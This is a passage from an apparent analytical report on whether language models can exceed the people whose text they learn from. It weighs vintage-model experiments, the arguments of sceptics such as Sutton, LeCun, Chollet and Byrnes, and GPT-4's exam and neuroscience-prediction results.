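The output of a good random-number program illustrates the difference. A short program produced the digits, so an observer with unlimited computing power can predict every one. To an observer with limited computing power, they look highly random and have almost no learnable structure. Similarly, the factors in the prime list add nothing to an ideal predictor's loss, but a network that can't factor can predict them no better than random digits. E, the floor that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated, may therefore include text that is predictable in principle but not by the kind of networks they tested.

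Finzi and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Their rule, Rule 30, is easy to run forwards, but researchers believe it is hard to reverse. The model reached the lowest possible loss when it had to predict the later row from the earlier one, but its loss stayed above the minimum when it had to work backwards.

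They then hid some of the starting cells in a row of 32 and had the model predict the row four steps later. Doing this as well as possible requires working out what the hidden cells could have been. The model learned to do this, but the computation it needed in training grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as though it were checking every combination, of which there are 1,024 for ten hidden cells and about a million for twenty.

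Some inferences of this kind require much less computation. In another experiment, a program produced sequences of eight symbols from a table giving the chance that each symbol would follow each other one. The model had only part of the table, and it learned to use that part and estimate the rest from the sequence so far. The generating program had the full table, so it never had to estimate anything. Finzi and colleagues compare this to Sutskever's example of a murder mystery, in which the author may choose the murderer first, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to solve the crime.

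This is good evidence against the idea that a model can only learn procedures that its sources used. The paper's broader conclusion, that models can learn more information than the process that generated their data contains, is easier to misread, because learning more structure doesn't necessarily mean predicting better. In one of its examples, Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules produce patterns that move across a grid and collide. An observer with enough computing power can apply the rules, but a weaker one has to learn a catalogue of patterns and what happens when they meet. The weaker observer ends up with the longer program because it can't apply the rules directly. Finzi and colleagues also caution that epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular task.

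A real model can therefore infer less from text than the inferable-from-text ceiling, but the amount it can infer rises with the computation available. This amount rises steadily for some kinds of hidden fact, but may rise very slowly for others, such as the prime factors of a large number. With trial division, a thousandfold increase in computing power extends the search only to primes about three digits longer.

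### Models trained on old text

One way to test how much a model can infer from text is to train it only on text from before some date and see whether it can reach what people discovered afterwards. Silver and Sutton's thought experiment about ancient text has a similar design. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a demanding version in February 2026. The model would learn only what people knew in 1911 and then try to come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

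According to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an early attempt came from Michael Hla, an independent researcher, who trained a model called Machina Mirabilis only on text from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its outputs described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But the model mostly failed, producing plausible period language with little sign that it understood how the phenomena were related.

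Hla also supplied the thought experiment about a person in a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. Einstein had that idea in 1907, so the prompt included a step that a model with a 1900 cut-off would otherwise have had to find itself. This help would have made a success less impressive, and it makes the failure slightly more informative. But a model can fail because it is too small or was trained on too little text, and such a failure isn't evidence about what the text implies.

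Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, worked on a larger scale. Their model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, using the same design and the same amount of computation. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, but about half the gap disappeared once the researchers removed questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930. The two models performed similarly on basic language and number tasks.

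The researchers suspect that poor scans explain some of the remaining difference. In a separate experiment, a model trained on pages that conventional software had transcribed learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. So a vintage model may fall short of what can be inferred from the old books partly because it was trained on faulty transcriptions of them.

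Researchers showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few programs in Python, a language from 1991 that nothing in that text could have described, and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than ones trained on the web, though they slowly improved with size. All the correct answers were single-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best one, the model was given a function that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet, and it changed a plus sign to a minus to write the function that reverses the shift.

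Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. They may be right, but with 100 attempts and only one character to change, a model that copies its examples with small variations could also succeed by luck. The example programs in the prompt were also new information, so the test shows how well a model learns something new from a few examples, not what it could have deduced from text it had already seen.

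Another test measured how unpredictable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model, in bits per byte of text. Unpredictability rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. A natural interpretation is that the text of 1930 carries some information about the next few years and little about later decades. This assumes that the model's training text contained nothing about those years.

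### Later text gets in

The model's training data included text about some events after its cut-off. Levine and colleagues built a filter to remove documents containing later words and phrases, but an earlier, smaller version of talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version had details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can enter through a wrong date in a library catalogue, a modern introduction to an old book, or modern transcription software that inserts modern facts into old pages. Leaks about the 1930s and 1940s would make those years less surprising to the model, as would real foresight.

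*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) shows why checking for leaks is difficult. It tests TypewriterLM and other historical models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The models' surprise at the events generally rises around the intended cut-off, but the paper cautions that this pattern can't rule out leakage, so it also tests each model with direct questions about the events. A correct answer about a later event suggests a leak, but a wrong answer is informative only if the model can answer similar questions about earlier events, because a model that knows very little history could answer wrongly even if there was a leak.

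Later knowledge can also enter a model after pretraining. To turn talkie into a chatbot, its developers took example questions and answers from sources such as etiquette manuals and cookbooks, but used Anthropic's Claude to judge its replies. After this training, a smaller version wrote in the style of modern internet lists. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes a stricter approach for models with a cut-off at the end of 1999. It keeps a training conversation only if someone with no later knowledge could have produced it.

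Ordinary chatbots cannot replace these purpose-built models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that developers do not guarantee their published cut-off dates for use in experiments, and that a model may have information from a few months after its stated date. Even if the date is correct, the hidden instructions that accompany a model may mention something newer. The release date is a safer limit, as long as the developer does not change the model or those instructions afterwards.

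Leaked text could explain a vintage model's success, but not its failure. If such a model produced general relativity, sceptics could reasonably suspect that it had read a stray footnote about Einstein. The failures reported so far are therefore genuine, but they come from models much weaker than current ones. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model would provide a better test, although it would still be much weaker than a 2026 system.

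### Could anyone have inferred relativity from the text?

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that Einstein had too little experimental data to reach general relativity by generalising from observations. Einstein could not have deduced its axioms either, because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy concludes that Einstein relied on abduction, which means inventing a hypothesis that would explain the facts. He accepts that a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions, but holds that it is structurally incapable of the jump to those assumptions. He thinks a larger model would not be enough to overcome this, and that a model would need something like sensory experience from a realistic simulation of the physical world.

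This argument is about language models and doesn't show that the text of 1911 was insufficient. Astronomers had already published that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds a century faster than Newton's theory allows. An ideal reasoner could have generated many possible theories of gravity, discarded those that disagreed with published measurements, and preferred the simplest that remained. It is uncertain whether general relativity would have come first, but scarce data is much less of an obstacle to someone who can consider every hypothesis. The experience of falling or of standing in a lift is also easy to put into words. Zahavy's case is stronger as a claim about limited computation, because a real model can't search through all possible theories and needs a way to find the promising ones.

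Historical tests can't easily separate these explanations, since nobody knows exactly what the old text implies. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) therefore recommends artificial worlds with hidden laws as well as reconstructions of past discoveries. An artificial world has no later literature to leak, and its designer can check that the data are enough to identify the law.

An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues at MIT comes close to this design. As 张 reports, they trained a model on orbital mechanics data from many simulated solar systems, all of which obeyed Newton's laws, to see whether it would find the law of gravity. It learned something from the data but arrived at a different wrong law for each system. The data contained the answer, since one simple law covered all the systems, but the model missed it. This is probably because it could reduce its prediction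 error with separate approximations, and nothing in the training required them to agree.

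## Which version do the sceptics hold?

Few prominent sceptics hold any of the four versions exactly. Some come close to saying that models cannot exceed pooled human knowledge. Others think that text leaves out too much of the world, which amounts to a low limit on what a model can infer from text. Several have a different objection, such as that a model stops learning after release. The sceptics' claims also range in scope from pretraining alone to any system built on a language model, so a result that refutes one sceptic may not refute another.

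### Three claims in one paragraph

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton, predicts that AI agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from their own experience. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at Go, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. An early paragraph of the paper, on why human data will not be enough, contains three claims that are easy to confuse.

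One of Silver and Sutton's claims is about skill. They say that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities "to a competent level", but that imitation "in isolation has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important tasks. This puts the limit at "superhuman" and makes competence a level that imitation can at least reach, so "competent" need not imply a ceiling near the average writer. They don't define "superhuman", which could mean better than the best person or better than everyone together.

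The wording also leaves room for exceptions. Because the claim says "likely" and "many", a chess model that outplays the weak players it learned from is not a counterexample. Nor is a system trained further by trial and error, because the claim covers imitation "in isolation". Only a purely imitative model that was superhuman at a wide range of important tasks would refute it.

Silver and Sutton write that AI developers have already used most high-quality human data, or soon will, and that progress from such data alone is "demonstrably slowing". This is a claim about supply, and it could be true under any of the four ceilings. Running out of human data would not imply that a model trained on it could never outdo the people who produced it.

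Silver and Sutton's definition of high-quality data reintroduces a ceiling, though. They define it as data "that can actually improve a strong agent's performance", so less text qualifies as the agent gets stronger. If an agent could learn only from people better than itself, no text would qualify once it matched the best writer. The chess experiments show that agents aren't always limited in this way, although the networks with stronger teachers gained less, roughly as Silver and Sutton would expect.

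The remaining claim is that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond current human understanding and "cannot be captured by existing human data". If "captured" means "stated", this is true by definition, because a theorem already published isn't new. But that doesn't limit models to what people have stated, since a model may be able to work out the rest. If "captured" means "implied", it is a strong claim about what can be inferred from text. It is wrong about theorems and about medical hypotheses like Swanson's, but often right about technologies, because somebody has to build them and see whether they work.

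Later in the paper, Silver and Sutton come much closer to the pooled-knowledge ceiling. They write that reinforcement learning centred on human judgement has imposed a new ceiling: "agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". They also warn that an agent without contact with the world will become an "echo chamber" of that knowledge. In neither passage do they say whether existing knowledge includes everything that can be inferred from it.

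### An agent trained on ancient thought

Silver and Sutton support their view with a thought experiment. An agent trained on human thoughts and expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. One trained on those from 1,000 years ago might have appealed to God, one from 300 years ago to Newtonian mechanics, and one from 50 years ago to quantum mechanics. They argue that moving beyond each way of thinking took hypotheses, experiments and observations.

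This is a very plausible description of how an imitator behaves by default. The claim that text could not have taken the agent further is harder to defend, and the four dates do not support it equally well. The writing that survives from 5,000 years ago is mostly accounts and lists, so even an ideal reasoner could have learned very little physics from it. By 1911, however, the scientific literature contained centuries of measurements, including the anomaly in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain.

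Progress did require contact with the world, but often one person made the observations and another made sense of them. Tycho Brahe spent decades measuring the positions of the planets, and his records gave Johannes Kepler much of what he needed to work out that Mars moves in an ellipse. An agent trained only on "thoughts and expert answers" would lack such records, but a language model's training text includes tables of data as well as opinions about them.

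The thought experiment also doesn't compare the model with a human in the same position. A brilliant person locked in a library of ancient texts, with no way to run an experiment, would probably not have reached quantum mechanics either. Lack of contact with the world holds both back, and imitation may have little to do with it. So the argument supports a low ceiling on what is inferable from text written up to an early date, and a higher ceiling for later dates. A model that worked out a theory after training only on text from before that theory would count against the argument.

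### Sutton's complaint about goals and feedback

Patel's September 2025 interview with Sutton, *Richard Sutton*, was more about what kind of thing a language model is than about how good it can get. Sutton said that language models are about "mimicking people", while intelligence is about working out what to do. They can predict what a person would say, but he thinks they can't predict what will happen.

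Sutton's main complaint was that language models have no goal. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so an agent can check its beliefs about the right action against the result. A language model in conversation gets no result that shows whether its reply was right. Sutton therefore rejected Patel's suggestion that pretraining gives a model useful prior knowledge to build on by trial and error. Prior knowledge is an early belief about the truth, and he argued that the language-model setup contains no truth for it to be about: "There's no right thing to say."

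This is too strong as a description of pretraining, since some of the tokens a model must predict, such as the yield in a laboratory report, record what happened in the world. Sutton answered a similar point by saying that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will give it in response. That fits a model talking to a user better than one learning from old reports. Still, no document records what will happen after this model advises a particular person, so the model can't learn that from its training text.

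These objections are not claims about a ceiling, because Sutton could make them whatever a model scored. Suppose a frozen model correctly diagnosed 92 of the 100 patients in the example of the three doctors, more than the doctors could manage together. Sutton could accept that score and still object that the model had no goal and would learn nothing from the eight patients it got wrong.

Sutton does make two remarks in the interview about a limit. He expects language models to reach "the limits of the data" and lose out to systems that can get more data from experience, which is again a point about the supply of data. And when Patel imagined advanced AIs passing their expertise on to later ones, Sutton replied that if those AIs were not already superhuman, "the knowledge that they might impart would be not superhuman". Here he treats a learner as limited by its teachers, which is the idea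 behind the best-writer ceiling. The idea is false as a general rule, because a model can combine the knowledge of different teachers and leave out errors they don't share.

Sutton also made an exception for mathematics. When Patel pointed out that language models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that mathematics involves carrying out the consequences of assumptions, and that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, whereas the empirical world has to be learned. The AI proofs of 2026 therefore don't count against his view. A fairer test would be whether a system that starts as a language model can learn to act in an unfamiliar part of the physical world, and whether it can do as well as systems that learned from experience from the start.

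Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of intelligence. A reader's comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Richard Sutton* suggests that Patel had science, mathematics and engineering in mind, while Sutton was thinking of infants. That seems right. Sutton said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and called language "a small veneer". Someone with that view has little reason to be impressed by a model's exam results, or to care much which writers the model outperforms.

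### Sutton in 2026

By 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed had founded Oak Lab, a company to build agents that keep learning. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton gave a more definite verdict on language models than he had in 2025. He drew on his argument in the 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that methods that improve with more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Language models were at first a success for that principle because they could absorb the whole internet. But the internet is finite, so he thinks their dependence on human knowledge will eventually hold them back.

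This view rests on what Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulation of it. For this reason, they call synthetic data (training data that a program generates) "a big mistake". Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, as a bat does. Developers would need experts who understood the problem before they could generate suitable data, but they wouldn't need those experts if the drone learned from its own flights.

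For some facts, this does commit the sceptics to a ceiling set by what can be inferred from text. A robot cannot infer from any collection of text how worn its own motors are, nor can an assistant infer what its new client dislikes. This limit is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how far a model could surpass people at tasks for which the text is sufficient.

Sutton also ridiculed the idea of getting "PhD-level experience and expertise out of something that doesn't learn at all anymore". But someone can have expertise without still learning. A surgeon who lost the ability to form new memories this morning would still have a surgeon's knowledge this afternoon, though they would fall behind over the following years. Sutton's argument applies to a frozen model only in that it, too, would fall behind.

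The 2026 interview is a little softer in tone and contains some small concessions, but the position has hardly changed. In 2025 Sutton had said that beginning without a goal was "exactly starting in the wrong place". In 2026 Javed said developers could do as much pretraining as they wanted, provided the model went on learning afterwards. Javed also agreed that Cursor, a coding tool that updates its models with data from its users, was already doing a form of continual learning, though an inefficient one. Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning should be friends and become enemies only in practice, but he had said much the same a year earlier.

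### Patel's reply

Shortly after the 2025 interview, Patel (2025) restated Sutton's case in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* and then disputed it. Patel's restatement included the claim that a model trained on all data up to 1900 probably couldn't come up with relativity, which Sutton had not said in the interview. This addition makes Sutton's position look more like a claim that models have a ceiling than it did in Sutton's own words.

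Patel mainly argues that imitation and reinforcement learning are not opposites. Predicting a token is like a very short episode of reinforcement learning, in which the model guesses and is rewarded according to how much probability it gave the right token. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't remove the ceiling, because what people wrote still determines the reward. Patel accepts this, but thinks it matters more whether imitation helps a model learn from the truth later. The Olympiad medals suggest that it does, since nobody knew how to train a model to that level by trial and error from scratch.

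The example of Go is better support. AlphaGo started from records of human games, and its successor, AlphaZero, started from only the rules. AlphaZero was stronger, but both were superhuman. So a system that starts by imitating people can surpass them once it begins to learn in other ways. Patel also borrows Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuel. The supply of fossil fuel is limited, but industrial civilisation needed it before it could build solar panels.

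None of this conflicts with Silver and Sutton's claim about imitation "in isolation". Their example of the coming era is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Patel even expects the successors of language models to follow Sutton's vision. He and Sutton disagree about the best route there, and whether it goes through language models.

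Patel conceded that the models' inability to learn on the job was a real gap, and pressed the point harder two months later. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel wrote that if a human-like learner were really close, "this whole approach of training on verifiable outcomes is doomed". Developers were paying for practice environments that taught models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. The idea is that a human-like learner would pick up such skills as it worked, as a new employee does. Patel had just defended reinforcement learning on language models and was now expressing scepticism about it, but the objection again concerns how a system learns rather than how capable its teachers are.

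### "Human level" and "B+"

The philosopher Toby Ord comes closer to the usual form of the claim. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), he wrote that reinforcement learning, unlike next-token prediction, has a track record of letting systems "burst through the human level" by finding solutions beyond their training data. This implies that imitation tends to stop around human level, which of the four versions is closest to the best-writer ceiling.

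But Ord writes only that reinforcement learning is the method known for passing the human level, which is a weaker claim than that imitation can't pass it. The small chess models that outplayed their teachers are therefore an exception to Ord's generalisation, and it would take many more to overturn it. The record of reinforcement learning also comes largely from systems with a narrow task. According to Patel, Ord had pointed out that MuZero, a later game-playing system from DeepMind, had to be trained separately for each game, and wondered whether reinforcement learning could teach only one thing at a time. In the same essay, Ord is pessimistic about how far reinforcement learning can take language models, so Ord's scepticism about imitation doesn't come with optimism about what replaces it.

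In June 2026 Martin Casado, a venture capitalist at Andreessen Horowitz, used the phrase "B+ player" to describe language models. A B+ is above average but below the best. The phrase alone doesn't show whether he meant a limit on what language models can do or a description of the models of mid-2026. A limit at that level would fall between the average-writer and best-writer ceilings, and a model that matched the best specialist in the specialist's own field would refute it. A description of the mid-2026 models would imply no limit, because later models might be better.

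A model with a permanent B+ could still do better overall than any one of the people it imitates, if it earned that grade in every subject. Suppose a model could diagnose 85% of the patients each of the three doctors can diagnose in that doctor's own specialty. It would be worse than the cardiologist on hearts, the dermatologist on skin and the neurologist on nerves, but over the whole test it would diagnose about 64 patients, compared with 60 for the best of the three doctors.

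### LeCun and the limits of language

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has been a persistent critic of language models. In a 2022 essay in the magazine Noema, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". They argued that language carries only a small part of human knowledge, and that people understand the rest through seeing and acting. Their argument is about ability, unlike Bender and Koller's octopus argument, which was about meaning. It is a clear case of the inferable version of the claim, with the ceiling on what can be inferred from text set below human level.

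LeCun later quantified it. A large language model of 2024 was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain roughly 20 million bytes a second, which adds up to about 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times as much. The comparison shows how much a child sees, but bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. An hour of looking at a wall sends the brain a great deal of data and teaches very little. People who are blind from birth receive almost none of this data, although they do have touch, hearing and the experience of moving about. They grow up no less intelligent, so the volume of visual data can't be what matters most.

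LeCun has another argument, which has nothing to do with the skill of the writers. If every token has a probability e of taking an answer irrecoverably off course, and the errors are independent, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If the error rate per token, e, is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1%. In talks in 2023, LeCun concluded from this that language models that write one token after another are "doomed". The argument's weak assumption is that mistakes can't be repaired. If a model notices and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, the effective error rate falls to one in ten thousand, and the 1,000-token answer is correct about 90% of the time. Models that reason at length do correct themselves, and their long successful answers are good evidence against the pessimistic version of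 the formula.

LeCun's 2022 claim covers only systems trained on language alone, so current models that also learn from images and video can't refute it. But LeCun doesn't think that adding images to the same design would be enough. He proposes a system that learns to predict, in abstract terms, what will happen in the physical world, without generating every word or pixel. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to found a company that would build such systems, which suggests he hasn't changed his mind.

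### Chollet and unfamiliar problems

François Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, which runs a series of tests made up of unfamiliar puzzles. Chollet's most quoted line is that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", where AGI means AI with human-like general intelligence. Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated it in October 2026, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, but Chollet said it to Patel in June 2024. Chollet's complaint was that OpenAI had led the industry to stop publishing its best research, and that language models had drawn attention and money away from other ideas. The line doesn't commit Chollet to any of the four versions, because a field can waste ten years on a method even if that method has no ceiling.

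The technical argument behind it is more relevant. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and distinguishes it from skill itself. On this definition, a model could beat every expert at thousands of familiar tasks and still show little intelligence, because it had practised them all so much. Each ARC puzzle shows a few small coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Ordinary people find many of these puzzles easy. When an early language model failed them, it did worse than the average person, so no version of "as good as the humans it imitates" describes the failure well.

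Chollet has given up this claim, at least in part, for models that also reason at test time, but not for pretraining alone. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, scored as high as 87.5% on the first ARC test. Chollet called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks as earlier GPT models could not. But Chollet attributed the gain to o3's reasoning during the test, and pointed out that four years of larger pretrained models had raised the score only from 0% to 5%.

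### Byrnes on imitating a learner

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, makes the most carefully limited argument. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he argues that a model can imitate what a person knows but not how the person goes on learning. He thinks language models are good at imitating a person today, and also good at imitating that person after a month's study of an established branch of mathematics. But he thinks the models can't reproduce the process that leads from one to the other, at least not well enough to imitate somebody who spends years building a field that isn't in the training data.

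To show why, Byrnes describes a network that learns to play an Atari game by trial and error over a million steps. A second network learns to predict every move the first one makes along the way. Its developers then freeze its parameters and have it continue in the same way. The first network improved because its parameters changed at every step, and the second would have to reproduce the effect of those changes using only what it computes as it runs. Byrnes thinks that is practically impossible, and that the only realistic way to get the result of a million steps of learning is to carry them out.

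Byrnes says that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power would succeed, because it could consider every possible learning procedure and find the right one, so the obstacle isn't missing information. In this report's terms, the ideal reasoner could succeed where a real network can't. The argument also sets no limit on how well today's models can perform relative to their writers. Byrnes warns readers not to conclude that language models are dumb or can't possibly lead to superintelligence, and allows that a future model might match what a country full of geniuses could do in one minute. But Byrnes claims it couldn't match what they would do if sealed off for a hundred years, during which they would found new sciences and then build on them.

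Byrnes also proposes a test in which developers remove all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from a model's training text and then put linear-algebra textbooks in its prompt. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail at tricky questions the books don't answer, because each idea in the subject depends on earlier ones and a network has only a fixed number of layers in which to build them all up from scratch each time it produces a token.

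In the discussion below the post, one reader objected that the model could write its own explanations as it went along, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write ones it could easily use. Byrnes answered that such notes would only add to the textbook, and that the network would be just as untrained to understand them. Both positions are coherent, and nobody has run the test. The experiment in which a model answered far more two-step questions after writing down the intermediate answer slightly supports the reader's view. But that model already had the relevant concepts in its parameters, whereas Byrnes's test would use a model without them.

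The argument was originally about imitation, and some readers asked why it should apply to models also trained with reinforcement learning. Byrnes admitted to having moved loosely between several claims and then separated them. One, which Byrnes doesn't hold very firmly, is that current language models get their abilities mainly from imitation. The notes to *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* similarly describe what later training adds as a "thin layer". A stronger claim is that no training of any kind can teach a frozen network to stand in for one that keeps learning. If that is right, adding reinforcement learning before release wouldn't help, because the network would need to keep changing afterwards.

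### Does anyone defend the average-writer ceiling?

None of these sceptics holds the average version. The closest phrases are "competent level", which is a minimum, and "B+ player", which is above average. In the 2025 interview, Sutton contrasted what a particular colleague likes with "what average people like", but his point was that a model has no information about an individual it hasn't encountered, not that its skill is mediocre.

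This evidence is thin, because a handful of well-known researchers and investors is too few to show that nobody prominent believes in the average-writer ceiling. People often say in conversation that a chatbot gives you the average of the internet, and this version of the claim seems to be held mostly by the general public. It is also easy to refute as a limit on ability, and even people who argue against imitation ceilings tend to address a stronger version, such as the best-writer ceiling. Refuting the average-writer ceiling therefore doesn't answer any of the sceptics discussed here.

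| Sceptic and date | Words | Version | What it covers | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver and Sutton, 2025, on skill | "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" | Best-writer or pooled-knowledge | Imitation alone | A purely imitative model that is superhuman at many important tasks |
| Silver and Sutton, 2025, on discovery | "cannot be captured by existing human data" | Pooled-knowledge, or a low inferable-from-text ceiling | Existing human data | Major discoveries worked out from existing text alone |
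| Sutton, September 2025 | "There's no right thing to say" | None | Systems without a goal or feedback from the world | A system built on a language model that learns an unfamiliar environment as well as one trained on experience |
| Sutton, 2026 | "Their weights never change" | Inferable-from-text for local facts, otherwise none | Any system that is frozen after training | A frozen system that keeps improving in a new job for years, as a person does |
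| Ord, October 2025 | "burst through the human level" | Best-writer, by implication | Pretraining | Imitative models that regularly pass the human level |
| Casado, June 2026 | "B+ player" | Between average-writer and best-writer, if it is a limit | Unclear | A model that matches the best specialist in the specialist's own field |
| LeCun, with Browning, 2022 | "will never approximate human intelligence" | Inferable-from-text, set below human level | Systems trained on language alone | A text-only model that understands the physical world as well as people do |
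| Chollet, 2024 | "set back progress to AGI" | None | Pretraining, since Chollet's partial change of mind about o3 | A purely pretrained model that learns new kinds of puzzle from as few examples as people need |
| Byrnes, March 2026 | "You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn" | None | Any frozen network, even after reinforcement learning | Success in the linear-algebra test |

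## What do GPT-4-era models show about each version?

The GPT-4 era ran from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 to that of GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Developers trained the models of this period mostly to predict human text and then tuned them on demonstrations and human preferences. These models are therefore the best large-scale evidence about what imitation can do. (The first reasoning models, which also learned from checked results, came out late in the period and raise a different question.)

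GPT-4's exam results probably come mainly from pretraining rather than from the tuning. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base model with the tuned one on multiple-choice exam questions and found that they did equally well on average.

Researchers often compared GPT-4-era models with people, but which people they needed depends on the version of the claim. They needed typical people to test the average-writer ceiling, the best person at the task to test the best-writer ceiling, and a group's combined answers to test the pooled-knowledge ceiling. The inferable-from-text ceiling requires no human comparison. If a model that learned only from text scores 80%, an ideal reasoner with the same text could score at least 80%, so every such result sets a minimum for that ceiling.

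The people in a study are also rarely the people who wrote the training text. A model that beats online volunteers on questions about law may still be worse than the average author of a legal textbook.

### Exams

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on exams written for people. It got the top mark in nine of 15 Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and scored in the 99th percentile or above on the semifinal of a biology olympiad. But it scored below the 45th percentile on both Advanced Placement English exams, and its rating on the programming site Codeforces was below the 5th percentile. Low scores like these are only weak evidence that language models cannot exceed the humans they imitate.

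The most famous result was on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. OpenAI reported a score of 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced that percentile to charts from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, so they score lower than candidates in general. Martínez kept GPT-4's score and changed the comparison group:

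| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th–48th | 69th | 15th |

Lawyers presumably write most legal text, so the people who passed the bar exam are probably the closest match to the writers GPT-4 learned from. Compared with them, GPT-4 scored about average, as the average-writer ceiling predicts. However, that average combines a good multiple-choice score with a poor essay score. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the essays had been graded, so the essay percentiles are less reliable.

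The same model could also do better with a different prompt. Martínez found that giving GPT-4 worked examples with written reasoning raised its multiple-choice score, while changing the temperature made no significant difference. If GPT-4's errors had been scattered like those in the earlier voting examples, a lower temperature should have helped. Perhaps it didn't because the tuning had already concentrated the model's probability on its top answers.

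Martínez also objects that GPT-4 had absorbed so much text that it in effect took a closed-book exam with the book open. This is a fair objection to treating the score as a measure of legal skill, but it matters less for the ceiling claim, since remembering what people wrote is one way an imitator could outperform them. Still, a lawyer with access to a library would be a better comparison.

### Leaked questions and human answer keys

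A model may have read the exam questions and their answers during training, which would raise its score and make that score weaker evidence that models can exceed the humans they imitate. OpenAI found that GPT-4 had seen a minority of the questions, so it also scored each exam without them and reported the lower result. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, points out that OpenAI's documentation does not make clear whether these checks covered the bar exam, and assumes that GPT-4 may have seen every past question. A search for matching text can also miss reworded questions.

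Even if nothing leaked, another limit would remain. Suppose an expert writes a 100-question test and makes five mistakes in the answer key. A model that answers every question correctly scores 95, while one that makes only the expert's five mistakes scores 100. No score on this test could show that a model was better than the expert who wrote the key.

Such a test can still show that a model outscored other people, so it can refute the average-writer ceiling. It can also refute the best-writer ceiling if the best people take it and make mistakes that aren't in the key. But if a committee wrote the key with reference books at hand, the key is already a pooled answer, and no model can score higher than it. A key can also penalise imitation, as TruthfulQA's does by marking popular myths wrong. To measure performance above the experts, researchers need answers that come from experiments or future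 events rather than from experts.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took 200 recent abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and wrote a second version of each, with a different result but the same background and methods. The test was to pick the real abstract. They counted the version to which a model assigned the higher probability per token as its choice.

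The models averaged 81.4% and the 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The human average rose to 66.2% when only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the question were counted. Every model beat the overall human average, including some with only 7 billion parameters. Base models did better than their chat versions, so the ability came from pretraining and chat tuning reduced it.

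Most of the participants were doctoral students, postdocs or academic staff, the kind of people who write neuroscience papers, so the study is unusually good evidence against the average-writer ceiling. It also counts against the best-writer ceiling, but less decisively, because the 66.2% is an average over many self-declared experts, and the best neuroscientist in the world might score much higher.

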